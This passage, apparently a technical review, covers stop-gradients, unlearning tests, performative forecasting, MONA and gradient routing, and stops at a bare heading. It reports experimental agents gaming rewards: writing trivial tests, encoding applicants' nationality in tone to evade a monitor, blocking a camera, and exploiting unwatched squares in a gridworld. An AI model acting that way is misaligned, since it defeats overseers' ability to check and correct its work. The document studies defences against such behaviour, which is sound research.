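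Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs. A defence is suspect if a single step along the gradient finds more errors than many small steps, or if tests that cannot use the gradient do better than tests that can. It is also suspect if allowing larger changes to the image does not produce more errors, if even unlimited changes sometimes fail to cause an error, or if random changes find errors that following the gradient misses. Researchers now use these signs as a checklist, as in *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025). *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes an "unwritten rule" that developers should now also test defences on AutoAttack, a standard benchmark designed partly to expose obfuscated gradients.

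Standard benchmarks have not solved this problem. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, found no single procedure that covers deterministic models, randomized models, models that handle several kinds of input, and AI agents. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that robustness is harder to define and evaluate for language models than it was for image classifiers, because they have no single well-defined task to protect.

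### Which tests show removal

For both gradient reversal and obfuscated gradients, researchers relied on a test that used the signal the method had altered. Reversal trains the features so that one classifier cannot predict the attribute from them. If training succeeds, that classifier will do badly even if the features still encode the attribute. A defence that makes gradients useless will pass a gradient-based test even if the defended model still makes the same errors. The same concern applies when developers train a model against a detector and then use that detector to check the model.

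A fresh probe, meaning a new classifier trained on the frozen features, is a stronger test because the features have not adapted to it. Testers should use several kinds of probe and data that neither the network nor its built-in classifier saw in training. If any probe beats chance on new data by more than sampling error can explain, the information is still in the features, although the network may not use it. If they all fail, a different probe or more data might still reveal it.

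Probes also examine only the features at a chosen point in the network, so they can miss a capability that remains in the weights. To check for this, a tester can retrain the whole altered model on the material it was supposed to have lost. Brief fine-tuning can bring a capability back, as it did for the language model Yi-6B. Any capable model can learn new material eventually, so the tester also needs a comparison model that never learned the material. If the altered model recovers the capability with much less training than the comparison model needs to learn it, removal was probably incomplete.

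Work on image generators shows why one kind of test is not enough. *BARRIER* (2026) reports results for AdvUnlearn, a method that uses adversarial training to stop a generator from producing nudity. Two tests recovered nudity in 3.4% and 0% of cases, but a third recovered it in 66.3%. Another adversarially trained method, STEREO, stayed below 5% on all three tests, so not every method of this type has this weakness.

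*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) also found that some erasure methods left substantial knowledge of the concept in the model, while others removed it more thoroughly. *Beyond Prompt Attacks* (2026) examined the internal signal that guides image generation, rather than the prompt, in 31 models altered to erase a concept. Its probe revived the concept in two of the five models altered by one fine-tuning method and in all eight altered by a method that edits the weights with a formula. Methods that only steered the generator during image generation had left the concept untouched.

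## Stop-gradients that take away an incentive

Gradient reversal gives a network an incentive to hide information from a classifier, while a stop-gradient can take an incentive away. If a loss depends on two quantities and a stop-gradient blocks the gradient to one of them, training no longer changes that quantity to lower the loss. This can keep an image network from making its own task trivial, and it might keep a forecasting system from changing the events it forecasts.

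### One missing term and a collapsed network

*Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) presents SimSiam, a method that learns from photographs without labels. SimSiam makes two copies of each photograph and randomly alters each one, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. The same encoder turns each copy into a list of numbers, called its encoding. A small second network, the predictor, is trained to predict one copy's encoding from the other's.

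SimSiam trains an encoder on two altered copies of each photograph, using the encoding of one copy to predict the encoding of the other. The encoder could make this task trivial by producing the same numbers for every photograph. This failure, called collapse, leaves the encodings with no information about the images. To prevent it, SimSiam places a stop-gradient on the target encoding, so the gradient reaches the encoder only through the prediction. Each copy serves once as the target.

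Chen and He trained SimSiam on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They froze the encoder and trained a simple classifier on its output, and the classifier reached an accuracy of 67.7%. When they removed the stop-gradient and left everything else unchanged, accuracy fell to 0.1%, the same as guessing. The loss had quickly dropped to its lowest possible value, and the encoder was producing the same encoding for every image.

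Removing the predictor also reduced accuracy to 0.1%, even with the stop-gradient in place, and Chen and He explained why with a short calculation. If the two encodings are the numbers 3 and 1, and the loss is half their squared difference, the true gradients are 2 and −2, and gradient descent pulls the encodings together. With a stop-gradient on each target in turn, and the two losses averaged, the gradients are 1 and −1. The stop-gradient only halves the step size, so the encodings still collapse.

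Chen and He left open why the full method avoids collapse. One later explanation, in *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022), is that the predictor and the stop-gradient together add a gradient component that pushes the encodings away from their common centre.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, studied a simpler system, without an encoder, that they could solve exactly. Each image and class label is a point that training can move freely, and the loss pulls each image and its label together. The labels stay apart if every image clearly belongs to one class, but collapse begins when some images fit several labels equally well.

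Suppose two labels sit at 1 and −1 on a line, and a tenth of the images fit both. The ambiguous images settle at 0 and pull both labels towards them. The other images follow their own label, so nothing holds the labels apart, and they eventually meet. The labels come together about ten times more slowly than the images first fit to them, so in a real network, accuracy can rise for a while before it falls.

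Yao and colleagues then added a predictor that, in this one-dimensional case, multiplies every position by a number w. With a stop-gradient on the targets, the labels can rest at 1 and −1 if w² equals the share of unambiguous images, 0.9. Each label's own images then sit about 5% further out than the label. Restoring the terms the stop-gradient removes would pull each label inward with a signal of 0.1 per image, and each of its own images with a signal of about 0.105, so the labels could no longer rest there. Yao and colleagues proved that if any images are ambiguous, the labels can come to rest under the true gradient only at a single shared point. The proof assumes the predictor doesn't discard any direction entirely.

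Yao and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a small network on handwritten digits for 200 passes through the data. Without the stop-gradient, accuracy rose and then fell as the labels converged. When they added it, accuracy stayed high and the labels stopped converging. This was a single run, and they note that a run can still occasionally collapse, especially if training continues for much longer.

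The stop-gradient steers training away from collapse by changing the updates, while the value of the loss for any given network stays the same. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) proves, for its own losses, that a collapsed network still attains the lowest possible value with a stop-gradient in place. Anyone who chose between finished networks by loss alone could therefore still pick a collapsed one.

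### Forecasts that influence their own outcome

Some safety researchers have proposed building "oracle" AIs, which would answer questions or make forecasts but not pursue goals of their own. A published forecast can still affect the world. A newspaper's prediction of a bank run, for instance, may lead readers to withdraw their money. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines whether a forecaster that tries to maximize its score would still report what it believes.

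A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability of an event the forecaster cannot influence gives the best expected score. It is strictly proper if every other report gives a lower expected score. The quadratic score, which is the negative of the squared error, is strictly proper. If the forecast is p and the event's probability is q, the expected squared error is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where the first term measures the forecast's inaccuracy and the second measures how unpredictable the event is.

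Now let the probability depend on the forecast, so that q = f(p). The derivative of the expected score S(p, f(p)) has two terms:

- The accuracy term, ∂S/∂p, is the effect of changing the forecast while the event's probability stays the same.
- The influence term, ∂S/∂q · f′(p), is the effect of changing the event's probability through the forecast.

A stop-gradient on f(p) keeps the accuracy term and removes the influence term.

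If f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, then under the quadratic score the accuracy term is 0.6 − p and the influence term is p − 0.5. Their sum is 0.1 at every forecast, so the true gradient pushes the forecast up until it reaches 1.

| Forecast | Event's probability | Accuracy term | Influence term | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.22 |
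| 1.0 | 0.80 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

When the forecast is 1, the event's probability is only 0.8. With the stop-gradient, the forecast settles at 0.6, where it is accurate. The forecast of 1 still has the lower expected loss, 0.20 compared with 0.24. Its error adds 0.04 to the loss, but the event is more predictable at a probability of 0.8 than at 0.6, which reduces the loss by 0.08.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper scoring rule, not just the quadratic score, has cases where exactly one forecast is accurate but another scores better. If f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate, except possibly when it gives some outcome a probability of zero. In their 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes and a linear f, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged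 0.10.

A better scoring rule could in principle solve the problem without altering the gradient. Oesterheld and colleagues showed how to make the error as small as desired when there are two outcomes and the forecaster's influence has a known limit. But the rules this requires penalize the same small error vastly more at some probabilities than at others, and a model trained on such a rule might forecast badly at probabilities where the penalty is small. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

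### When training reaches an accurate forecast

An accurate forecast is a fixed point of f, meaning that f(p) = p. In a companion post on the Alignment Forum, Treutlein and Hudson proved that fixed points are exactly the forecasts that nobody could improve if the event's probability stayed where the forecast had put it. They also proved that gradient training with the stop-gradient converges to a fixed point under four conditions:

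- Training starts close enough to the fixed point.
- The steps are small enough.
- The scoring rule is strictly proper, and near the fixed point it is smooth and penalizes small errors.
- The function f is smooth there, with a slope below 1.

A simpler procedure repeatedly replaces the forecast p with f(p). In the example above, starting from 0, it gives 0.3, 0.45 and 0.525, halving the distance to 0.6 each time. It converges from any starting point if a change in the forecast always changes the event's probability by at most a fixed fraction, less than 1, of that change.

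The bank run shows why the slope and the starting point matter. Oesterheld and colleagues used the function f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), which has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, with slopes of 0.4, 1.225 and 0.64 respectively. Under the quadratic score, stop-gradient training settles at 10% if it starts below 60% and at 90% if it starts above 60%. Both forecasts are accurate, but a run is nine times as likely at 90%. The true gradient's best solution is a forecast of 100%, which is even worse for the bank because it makes a run 94.6% likely. Its expected loss is 0.054, compared with 0.09 at either stable fixed point.

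If f has jumps, there may be no accurate forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of officials who impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases exceeds 50%. If an outbreak always occurs without distancing and never occurs with it, any forecast above 50% makes the true probability 0 and any other forecast makes it 1. With a stop-gradient, the forecast would keep moving back and forth around 50%.

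Their remedy is to ask for two forecasts, one assuming that officials act and one assuming they don't. The forecast affects cases only through the officials' decision, so once that decision is fixed, the true probabilities no longer depend on the forecast. A correct answer then exists, but Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary scoring rules may still fail to reward it.

### How the influence term can return

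Ordinary supervised learning often includes this stop-gradient without anyone adding it. After the model makes a forecast and the outcome is recorded, the program differentiates the score while treating that outcome as a constant. On average, the update contains only the accuracy term. If the data are historical, the model's forecasts cannot have affected them, so training gives no advantage to forecasts that influence events.

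The protection depends on how the developer computes the update. Treutlein and Hudson point out that a policy gradient brings the influence term back. In the earlier example, forecasts of 1 lose 0.20 on average and forecasts of 0.6 lose 0.24, so a policy gradient would move the forecast towards 1. A search over training settings can have the same effect. If a developer tries many learning algorithms and keeps the one with the lowest total loss, the search favours algorithms that exploit their influence, even if each one contains a stop-gradient.

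Treutlein and Hudson also warn that an oracle with a stop-gradient may still steer the world toward outcomes for which a fixed point is easy to find. In their view, the safest oracles forecast only what they cannot influence. Among the rest, they prefer oracles with a stop-gradient, since these forecast accurately and do not choose between fixed points to improve their score. Their results apply to a forecaster that follows the intended updates, but a trained model might pursue some other objective on new questions.

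Removing the influence term is also a mistake when the developer wants the system to use its influence. *Performative Prediction made practical*, from ICLR Blogposts, considers a shop whose prices affect demand. Suppose the shop sells 4 units at a price of 2, and one fewer unit each time the price rises by 1. Revenue is highest at a price of 3, where the shop sells 3 units and earns 9. With a stop-gradient on demand, a higher price appears to raise revenue as long as anyone is buying, so training raises the price to 6, where the shop sells nothing. In the paper's simulation with 100 products, the version without the influence term settled at this kind of point, while a version that estimated the full gradient reached the prices with the highest revenue.

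### Later rewards and earlier actions

An AI agent that acts over many steps can influence its own later rewards, just as a forecaster can influence an event. In 2022, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt proposed path-specific objectives, which count an action's effect on reward only along approved chains of cause and effect. An article recommender could then earn reward for matching a reader's interests, but not for making those interests easier to match. The stop-gradient in the forecasting example follows the same principle, since the forecast can improve the score by becoming more accurate but not by changing the event.

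*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", applies a related idea to multi-step reward hacking. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the update for an action depends on the reward at that step and all later rewards, often with less weight on distant ones. Under MONA, it depends only on the reward at that step. To keep the agent useful on long tasks, an overseer adds an approval reward for actions that seem likely to help later. The overseer must judge this without seeing how the action turns out.

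Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Correct tests earn a reward of 1, whether they are thorough or trivial. The program earns the fraction of tests it passes, which would be 0.6 for thorough tests and 1 for trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the test-writing step with both rewards, for a total of 1.6 with thorough tests and 2 with trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA credits that step with 1 in either case, so the agent has no reason to prefer trivial tests. If the overseer can recognize thorough tests, the approval reward can favour them.

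MONA changes credit assignment, the choice of which rewards count towards which actions, but leaves backpropagation unchanged. The program still computes the gradient of each action's log probability exactly, through every weight, and MONA changes only the number that multiplies it. The update omits every term in the gradient of total reward in which a later reward reinforces an earlier action. Omitting these terms removes an incentive, just as omitting the influence term does for a forecaster. Farquhar and colleagues proved, in a causal model of the agent, that the agent has no incentive when it acts to control any later state or reward.

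### What MONA prevented in experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards at each step. Two of the environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google.

The first was the programming task, in which a language model checked whether the agent's tests were correct but not whether they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write simple tests that were easy to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests. The MONA agent earned less measured reward and wrote better programs. The comparison covered ten runs of each method. The researchers prompted the model to act as a bad programmer at the start so that it had room to improve, and they believe this affected how it explored and learned.

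In the second environment, the agent reviewed synthetic loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The data were deliberately biased so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

The ordinary agent learned to convey an applicant's nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances more critically for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and the monitor rarely objected. Changing only the nationality on the applications sharply reduced this agent's score, which showed that its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA agent's score did not change, and was about as high as an agent could achieve without using nationality.

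In one run of this experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the agent received more reward for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still encoded it indirectly, so the penalty did not cause the concealment. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the intended solution earns one reward. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in both boxes and earn two rewards. Agents that considered only the next reward did not learn to block the camera, but agents with a long enough horizon did. The researchers then added noise to the approval reward, so the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task. Even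 with a lot of noise, some horizons let the agent do the task without learning to block the camera.

### When approval depends on outcomes

MONA stops working if the approval reward depends on later outcomes. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval by scoring the decision that a frozen copy of the decision-making model made on each rewritten application, so the reward for the first step again included the result of the second. The agent could no longer coordinate with its own later step, but it learned to encode nationality in a tone that the frozen model responded to.

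*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) examines how much approval can depend on achieved outcomes before the protection fails, a question the original work left open. If approval depends entirely on outcomes, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. In practice, it is difficult for a developer to choose how much dependence to allow, because checking approval against real results is an obvious way to make it more accurate.

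MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the agent could write a program that recognized the expected test inputs and returned the stored answers. An agent still has an incentive to make its current action look better to the overseer than it is. Removing an incentive from training does not remove goals the model acquired in some other way.

MONA can reduce performance because it removes an agent's incentive to learn any long-term plan that its overseer cannot understand, whether harmful or excellent. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go-playing program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant, so an overseer judging it in advance would probably not have approved it. In January 2025, the researchers therefore advised developers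 to improve their monitoring before resorting to MONA, and recommended the method mainly for future systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate reliably.

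## Gradient routing, a way to choose where a network learns

Gradient routing lets a developer choose which part of a network each kind of data can change. It does this by blocking different gradients for different examples, whereas SimSiam blocks the same gradient for every photograph. Cloud and colleagues introduced gradient routing in October 2024. They wanted harmful capabilities to form in a part of the network that a developer could later delete, even if many of the harmful examples were unlabeled.

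### A weight on every edge

A network and its loss form a graph whose nodes are values such as weights, activations and the loss. An edge leads from each value to every value that depends on it directly. In the two-weight network y = w2·h, where h = w1·x, edges lead from w1 to h, from h and w2 to y, and from y to the loss L. Cloud and colleagues give each edge a number α, which can differ between training examples.

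Let Dᵢ(v) be the routed derivative at node v for training example i, meaning the signal that reaches v once the masks have acted. At the loss itself, Dᵢ(L) = 1. At every other node,

Dᵢ(v) = Σ αᵢ(v, u) · Dᵢ(u) · ∂u/∂v

where the sum covers every node u that v feeds directly. If every α is 1, this is the ordinary chain rule. Each derivative depends on the ones after it, so a zero on one edge also removes everything that would have travelled further back through that edge. In the two-weight network, a zero on the edge from h to y blocks the signal to w1, and a zero on the edge from w2 to y blocks the signal to w2.

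Storing a number for every edge and every example would take far too much memory. Cloud and colleagues instead sort the examples into a few groups, such as forget data and retain data, and mask only the outputs of a few layers. The extra multiplications take a negligible amount of computation. In PyTorch the method needs one line per masked layer:

`x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()`

In the forward pass, the two terms add up to the original activation, so the whole network still contributes to every prediction. In the backward pass, the gradient flows only through the first term, which multiplies it by the mask. The mask can be negative: with an activation of 2 and a mask of −0.75, the forward pass computes −1.5 + 3.5 = 2, and the backward pass turns a gradient of 1 into −0.75.

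Weights that take a masked activation as input still learn, as w2 did. This is partly why Shilov and colleagues later masked the gradients of the weights themselves.

### Splitting an encoding by digit

The simplest experiment used an autoencoder, a network whose encoder compressed each image of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and whose decoder rebuilt the image from all 32. Cloud and colleagues wanted one half of the encoding to hold the digits 0 to 4 and the other half the digits 5 to 9. They therefore let gradients from images of 0 to 4 reach the encoder only through the top 16 numbers, and gradients from images of 5 to 9 only through the bottom 16.

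Networks do not separate digits this way on their own, because the digits share strokes and curves. When the researchers trained an ordinary autoencoder only on 5 to 9, its encoding still held enough information for a new decoder to rebuild 0 to 4 just as accurately.

To check the split, they trained two extra decoders, called certificates, each to rebuild all ten digits from one half of the encoding. The certificates' gradients did not reach the encoder, so the encoder could not adapt to make them fail. This avoids the weakness of the built-in classifier in gradient reversal. The table gives the error of the certificate that used only the bottom half, as the average absolute difference per pixel over 20 runs.

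| How the autoencoder trained | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing with penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing without penalties | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Routing without penalties, one decoder per group | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Penalties without routing | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Only digits 5–9, no penalties | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Only digits 5–9, with an L1 penalty | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Routing for 5–9 only, with a stronger L1 penalty | 0.23 | 0.13 |

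With routing and penalties, the certificate produced nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4. The important penalty was an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of the encoding to the loss and so discourages storing the same information in two places. Without it, routing did not produce the split. An L1 penalty also produced much of the split in an autoencoder trained without the digits 0 to 4, so routing explains only part of the result in this experiment.

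The last row of the table is better evidence for routing, because there the digits 0 to 4 could update both halves, but most of the information about them stayed out of the bottom half. Other divisions of the digits gave similar figures, though the rebuilt images looked less cleanly separated.

Cloud and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a 34-layer network that sorted photographs into 100 classes. Routing again separated the two groups of classes, but the network's accuracy dropped significantly. Brief follow-up tests suggested that routing, rather than the L1 penalty, caused the drop.

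### Routing a single word

The layers of a modern language model pass information through the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to. Individual entries usually have no meaning a person can recognize. Cloud and colleagues tried to give one entry a meaning in advance. They trained a model with 303 million weights on educational web pages. Wherever the next token was "California", they masked the gradient in layers 6 to 18 on every entry of the stream except one.

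After training, they compared this entry with the vectors that the model uses to score each possible next token. "California" was the closest match, followed by fragments and variants of the same word, then Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida, Arizona and Sacramento. The 300 closest tokens also included "Schwarzenegger" and "almonds", and some with no evident connection, such as "timeout". The researchers had routed none of these other words.

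Changing this one number during text generation also changed the subject of the text. When the researchers added −30 to it, four of five sample passages mentioned California while discussing subjects such as wine and farming, though the writing was often incoherent. The fifth was about the nervous system.

The experiment shows that words related to the routed one also became linked to its entry. Ordinary language models also give similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, so once "California" had a strong link to the entry, some link to "Oregon" was to be expected. The experiment does not establish that the rest of the stream lacked information about California, which a developer would need to know before relying on deletion.

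### Expand, Route, Ablate

The main test of deletion used a model with 28 million weights and 400,000 simple children's stories written by a language model. The forget data were the stories that contained "tree", "forest" or "woodland", or their plurals, about 20% of the total. All other stories were retain data. The procedure, called Expand, Route, Ablate, or ERA, has three steps:

- **Expand:** the developer adds 64 new neurons to each of the first five layers.
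- **Route:** the model trains from scratch on all the stories. On selected tokens in the forget stories, the new neurons receive the true gradient and the original neurons in those layers receive a reduced or negative one.
- **Ablate:** the developer deletes the new neurons, then briefly fine-tunes the model on 64 retain stories to repair the damage.

The mask depended on how typical each token was of the forget stories. For "tree", which occurred only there, the multiplier on the original neurons was −0.75. For "bird", which was about four times as common in forget stories as in retain stories, it works out to about 0.27. For "room", it was 1, the same as in ordinary training.

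Besides choosing where learning happens, ERA uses its negative multiplier to push the original neurons to make "tree" harder to predict while the new neurons learn to predict it. Cloud and colleagues call this an internal tug of war. They worried that it might explain the results, and that deleting the new neurons would then leave a model that avoided certain words but had lost no knowledge. Their preliminary measurements suggested otherwise. Compared with a model that had never seen the forget stories, the ERA model had a higher average loss on the unrouted forget tokens and a lower average loss on the routed ones.

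The comparison included three other methods. Data filtering trained a new model without the labelled forget stories. RMU, short for "representation misdirection for unlearning", fine-tuned a trained model so that its activations on forget stories moved towards a random vector while its activations on retain stories stayed the same. The third was based on DEMix, an earlier design that gives each kind of data its own module.

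In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) had built language models with eight copies, called experts, of every feedforward layer, the part of a transformer that processes each token separately. Each expert served one source of text, such as medical papers or court opinions, and a document's label determined which expert processed it. Switching off an expert raised the model's average perplexity on that source from 18.2 to 28.5, compared with 30.6 for a model trained without the source. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. Because the sources still shared the attention layers and token embeddings, they could not guarantee that the model had forgotten everything from a source. For the stories, Cloud and colleagues used two experts per layer, one for forget data and one for retain data, and deleted the forget expert after training.

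They also varied the share of forget stories that were labelled. Every method treated unlabelled forget stories as retain data. They then measured how much each method raised the loss on new forget stories, both immediately and after further training on 64 forget stories.

With full labels, routing had no advantage over filtering. RMU produced the highest immediate loss, but retraining undid most of it. Filtering withstood retraining best. Once the researchers corrected for ERA's generally weaker performance, it was about as robust as RMU. Applying RMU after ERA worked better than either method alone.

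When some labels were missing, ERA raised the forget loss more than any other method, including filtering, both before and after retraining. The DEMix variant failed unless every forget story had a label, because deleting its forget expert otherwise lowered the loss on forget stories. The retain expert was trained on many more stories, including the unlabelled ones about trees, and it predicted forget stories better than the forget expert did.

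A control model went through the same expansion, deletion and fine-tuning without routing. Deletion had a negligible effect on it, so removing 320 neurons does not by itself explain the rise in loss. The L1 penalty does not explain the rise either, because it was so small that the control model's forget loss was 1.47 with or without it.

The model also had a higher loss on retain stories, and the increase grew with the amount of data routed. This complicates the comparison with filtering, because general damage to the model would raise the forget loss too. The sample stories show such damage. They came from models trained on four times as many stories, and Cloud and colleagues printed two for each prompt. Given a story about a big oak tree, the filtered model once continued it as if the tree were a shiny character named Bob who goes shopping for thread. The ERA model wrote broken sentences,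 but one of its stories had squirrels on a branch. In another, whose prompt did not mention trees, the characters found a toy "under a big, and the boy was very happy". The word "tree" would fit after "big". These few samples are not conclusive, but they look more like the output of a model that has trouble producing a word than of one that never encountered trees.

### Why unlabelled examples might follow labelled ones

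Cloud and colleagues proposed an effect they named absorption to explain the results with missing labels. Routing labelled examples to a region creates features there that are useful for related examples too. Because the whole network takes part in the forward pass, the model also uses these features on unlabelled examples and makes smaller errors on them. Smaller errors produce smaller gradients, which put weaker pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same features.

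A model with two weights shows how this could work. Suppose the output on a forget example is a + b, where a lies in the region to be deleted and b in the region to be kept. The correct output is 1, the loss is half the squared error, and both weights start at 0. Labelled examples update only a, and unlabelled examples update both. If half the examples are labelled and the steps are small, a moves about twice as far as b, so training ends with a near 2/3 and b near 1/3. Deleting a then leaves an output of about 1/3.

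Filtering would discard the labelled half and train on the rest. With enough training, b would reach 1, meaning the model had learned the whole capability. If 90% of examples had labels, routing would leave b at about 0.09, while filtering would still let it reach 1, though more slowly. When half of the examples have labels, a negative mask can lower b further. Multiplying the signal for b by −0.75 on labelled examples, as ERA does for "tree", leaves b at about 0.11.

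DEMix cannot benefit in this way because only one expert per layer takes part in each forward pass. In the example, the output would be a on labelled examples and b on unlabelled ones. Each weight would learn the full value of 1 separately, so b would still have that value after a was deleted.

The example leaves out retain data. If retain data also depend on the feature, they will train b towards it directly, and deleting a will leave the feature in place. This is the difficulty with what Cloud and colleagues call entangled capabilities. For instance, much of the knowledge needed to build a biological weapon is ordinary biology. They suggest that routing might remove a narrower set of abilities than a filter broad enough to catch everything relevant, but they do not claim that it escapes the trade-off.

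The story experiment supports absorption most directly, because the unlabelled forget stories were a random sample of the same kind as the labelled ones. The losses show that removal still worked when some labels were missing, but not where in the network the unlabelled stories were learned. Shilov and colleagues later examined the gradients in a different version of the method and found that unlabelled forget examples mainly changed the weights set aside for forget examples.

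### Removing virology with twenty words

In the story experiment, labelled and unlabelled examples were alike, but a developer's labels for hazardous knowledge are more likely to cover only its most obvious parts. Cloud and colleagues tested this case with a model of 700 million weights. They routed only 20 tokens, including "virus", "influenza", "DNA", "cell" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. They trained the model on about 13 billion tokens of educational web text plus half of a collection of biology papers that researchers use to test the removal of hazardous knowledge.

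After training, they deleted the 80 neurons in each layer and fine-tuned the model for 32 steps on the general web text, about 4 million tokens. Finally, they retrained it for 20 steps on two of the biology papers and recorded the lowest loss it reached on papers it had not seen.

| Text | Loss before deletion | After deletion | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology papers | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
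| Biology papers, without the 20 routed tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 | 2.738 |
| General web text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

Deletion alone was not selective, raising the loss by 1.94 on general text and 1.69 on the biology papers. The difference appeared only afterwards, when the loss on general text returned almost to its original level but the loss on the biology papers stayed 0.18 above where it started. That increase was still 0.17 when the researchers left out the 20 routed tokens, so the model had not merely become less likely to write those words.

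A reader objected that the recovery tests were unequal, since the model had trained on thousands of different passages of web text but repeatedly on the same two biology papers. The researchers then retrained the damaged model twelve times, using different data from its original mixture of web text and biology papers. The loss on general text again returned almost to its original level, while the loss on biology papers stayed about 0.1 above its original level.

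That is a fairer test, and some of the effect remained, but the difference is small. Loss on scientific papers is also only a rough guide to whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. The experiment didn't include a model trained on filtered data for comparison, so it doesn't show how much virology knowledge the routing removed.

### An agent that knows when nobody is watching

The last experiment applied routing to reinforcement learning. An agent moves on a five-by-five grid that holds a diamond and a ghost, and an episode ends when the agent reaches either one or after 32 steps. The developer wants the agent to go to the diamond, but the diamond's square and the ghost's square are each under oversight only with some probability, such as 1%. If the agent ends on one of these squares without oversight, the developer learns that it reached one of the two objects but not which one.

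The agent can see which squares are under oversight. In what Cloud and colleagues call naive training, the developer gives a reward of −1 for reaching a ghost under oversight, +1 for reaching either object in any other case, and 0 for running out of steps. The best strategy is to avoid ghosts under oversight and go to an unwatched ghost whenever it is closer than the diamond, and the trained agents learned to do this.

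The routed agent instead received a reward of 1 for reaching either object. Its network had a diamond expert and a ghost expert, and a gate g between 0 and 1 that mixed them:

output = g · (diamond expert) + (1 − g) · (ghost expert)

When an episode ended at a diamond under oversight, a stop-gradient blocked the update to the ghost expert, and an extra loss trained the gate towards 1. When it ended at a ghost under oversight, the stop-gradient blocked the update to the diamond expert instead, and the extra loss trained the gate towards 0. All other episodes updated both experts and the gate as usual. After training, the researchers fixed g at 1, which removed the ghost expert from every decision.

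With 5% oversight, this agent did about as well as the alternatives did with six times as much, and it still performed usefully at 1%. When oversight was below 40%, training only on episodes whose outcome the developer could see did not produce reliable diamond-seeking, however long training lasted, because those episodes were not a representative sample. The routed agent hardly ever sought out the ghost, but it would walk into one on the shortest path to the diamond.

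Routing and the learned gate were both necessary. The experts began to specialize with routing and a fixed gate, but then lost most of their specialization. They did not specialize reliably with a learned gate and no routing.

*Interpreting Gradient Routing's Scalable Oversight Experiment*, a replication published in April 2026, found that early stopping, a much simpler method, did almost as well as gradient routing. Naive training at first improves the agent's true performance, which then falls as the agent learns to exploit the missing oversight. The replication set aside some of the episodes with oversight, used them only to measure performance, and kept the version of the agent that scored best on them. Across eight runs at 1% oversight, the early-stopped agent scored slightly below the routed one. With more oversight, the two mostly scored about the same, although the routing figures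 for those comparisons were read off the original graph.

This removes most of the evidence that the gridworld needed routing. Early stopping works there because the agent learns to reach the diamond before it learns to exploit the gaps, and because the developer can set aside a representative sample of episodes. In a harder task, the agent might learn the exploit first or learn both together, and the developer might not have a representative sample. The early-stopped agent also has no separate ghost module to remove if it has already begun to learn the exploit. The replication presents its result as a strong baseline and does not reject the method.

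The replication also disputes the term "scalable oversight", which Cloud and colleagues used for the experiment. Researchers usually apply that term to methods that help people judge work they could not evaluate unaided, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. In the gridworld, the developer has perfectly reliable labels for a small share of episodes. The replication considers this closer to semi-supervised reinforcement learning, which combines a few reliably labeled episodes with many unlabeled ones.

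Cloud and colleagues raise a further difficulty for more realistic agents. They distinguish a capability, the processing that a behaviour requires, from a disposition, the processing that determines whether the agent engages in it. Defending computers and attacking them take many of the same skills, so a developer may be unable to separate the capabilities and may have to remove only the disposition to attack. The remaining modules would then control the agent in situations that the deleted one used to handle, and they might do so badly. Further training could repair this, but it could also bring the disposition back. The gridworld agent worked as soon as the researchers closed the gate, but a larger system might not.

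### What routing costs

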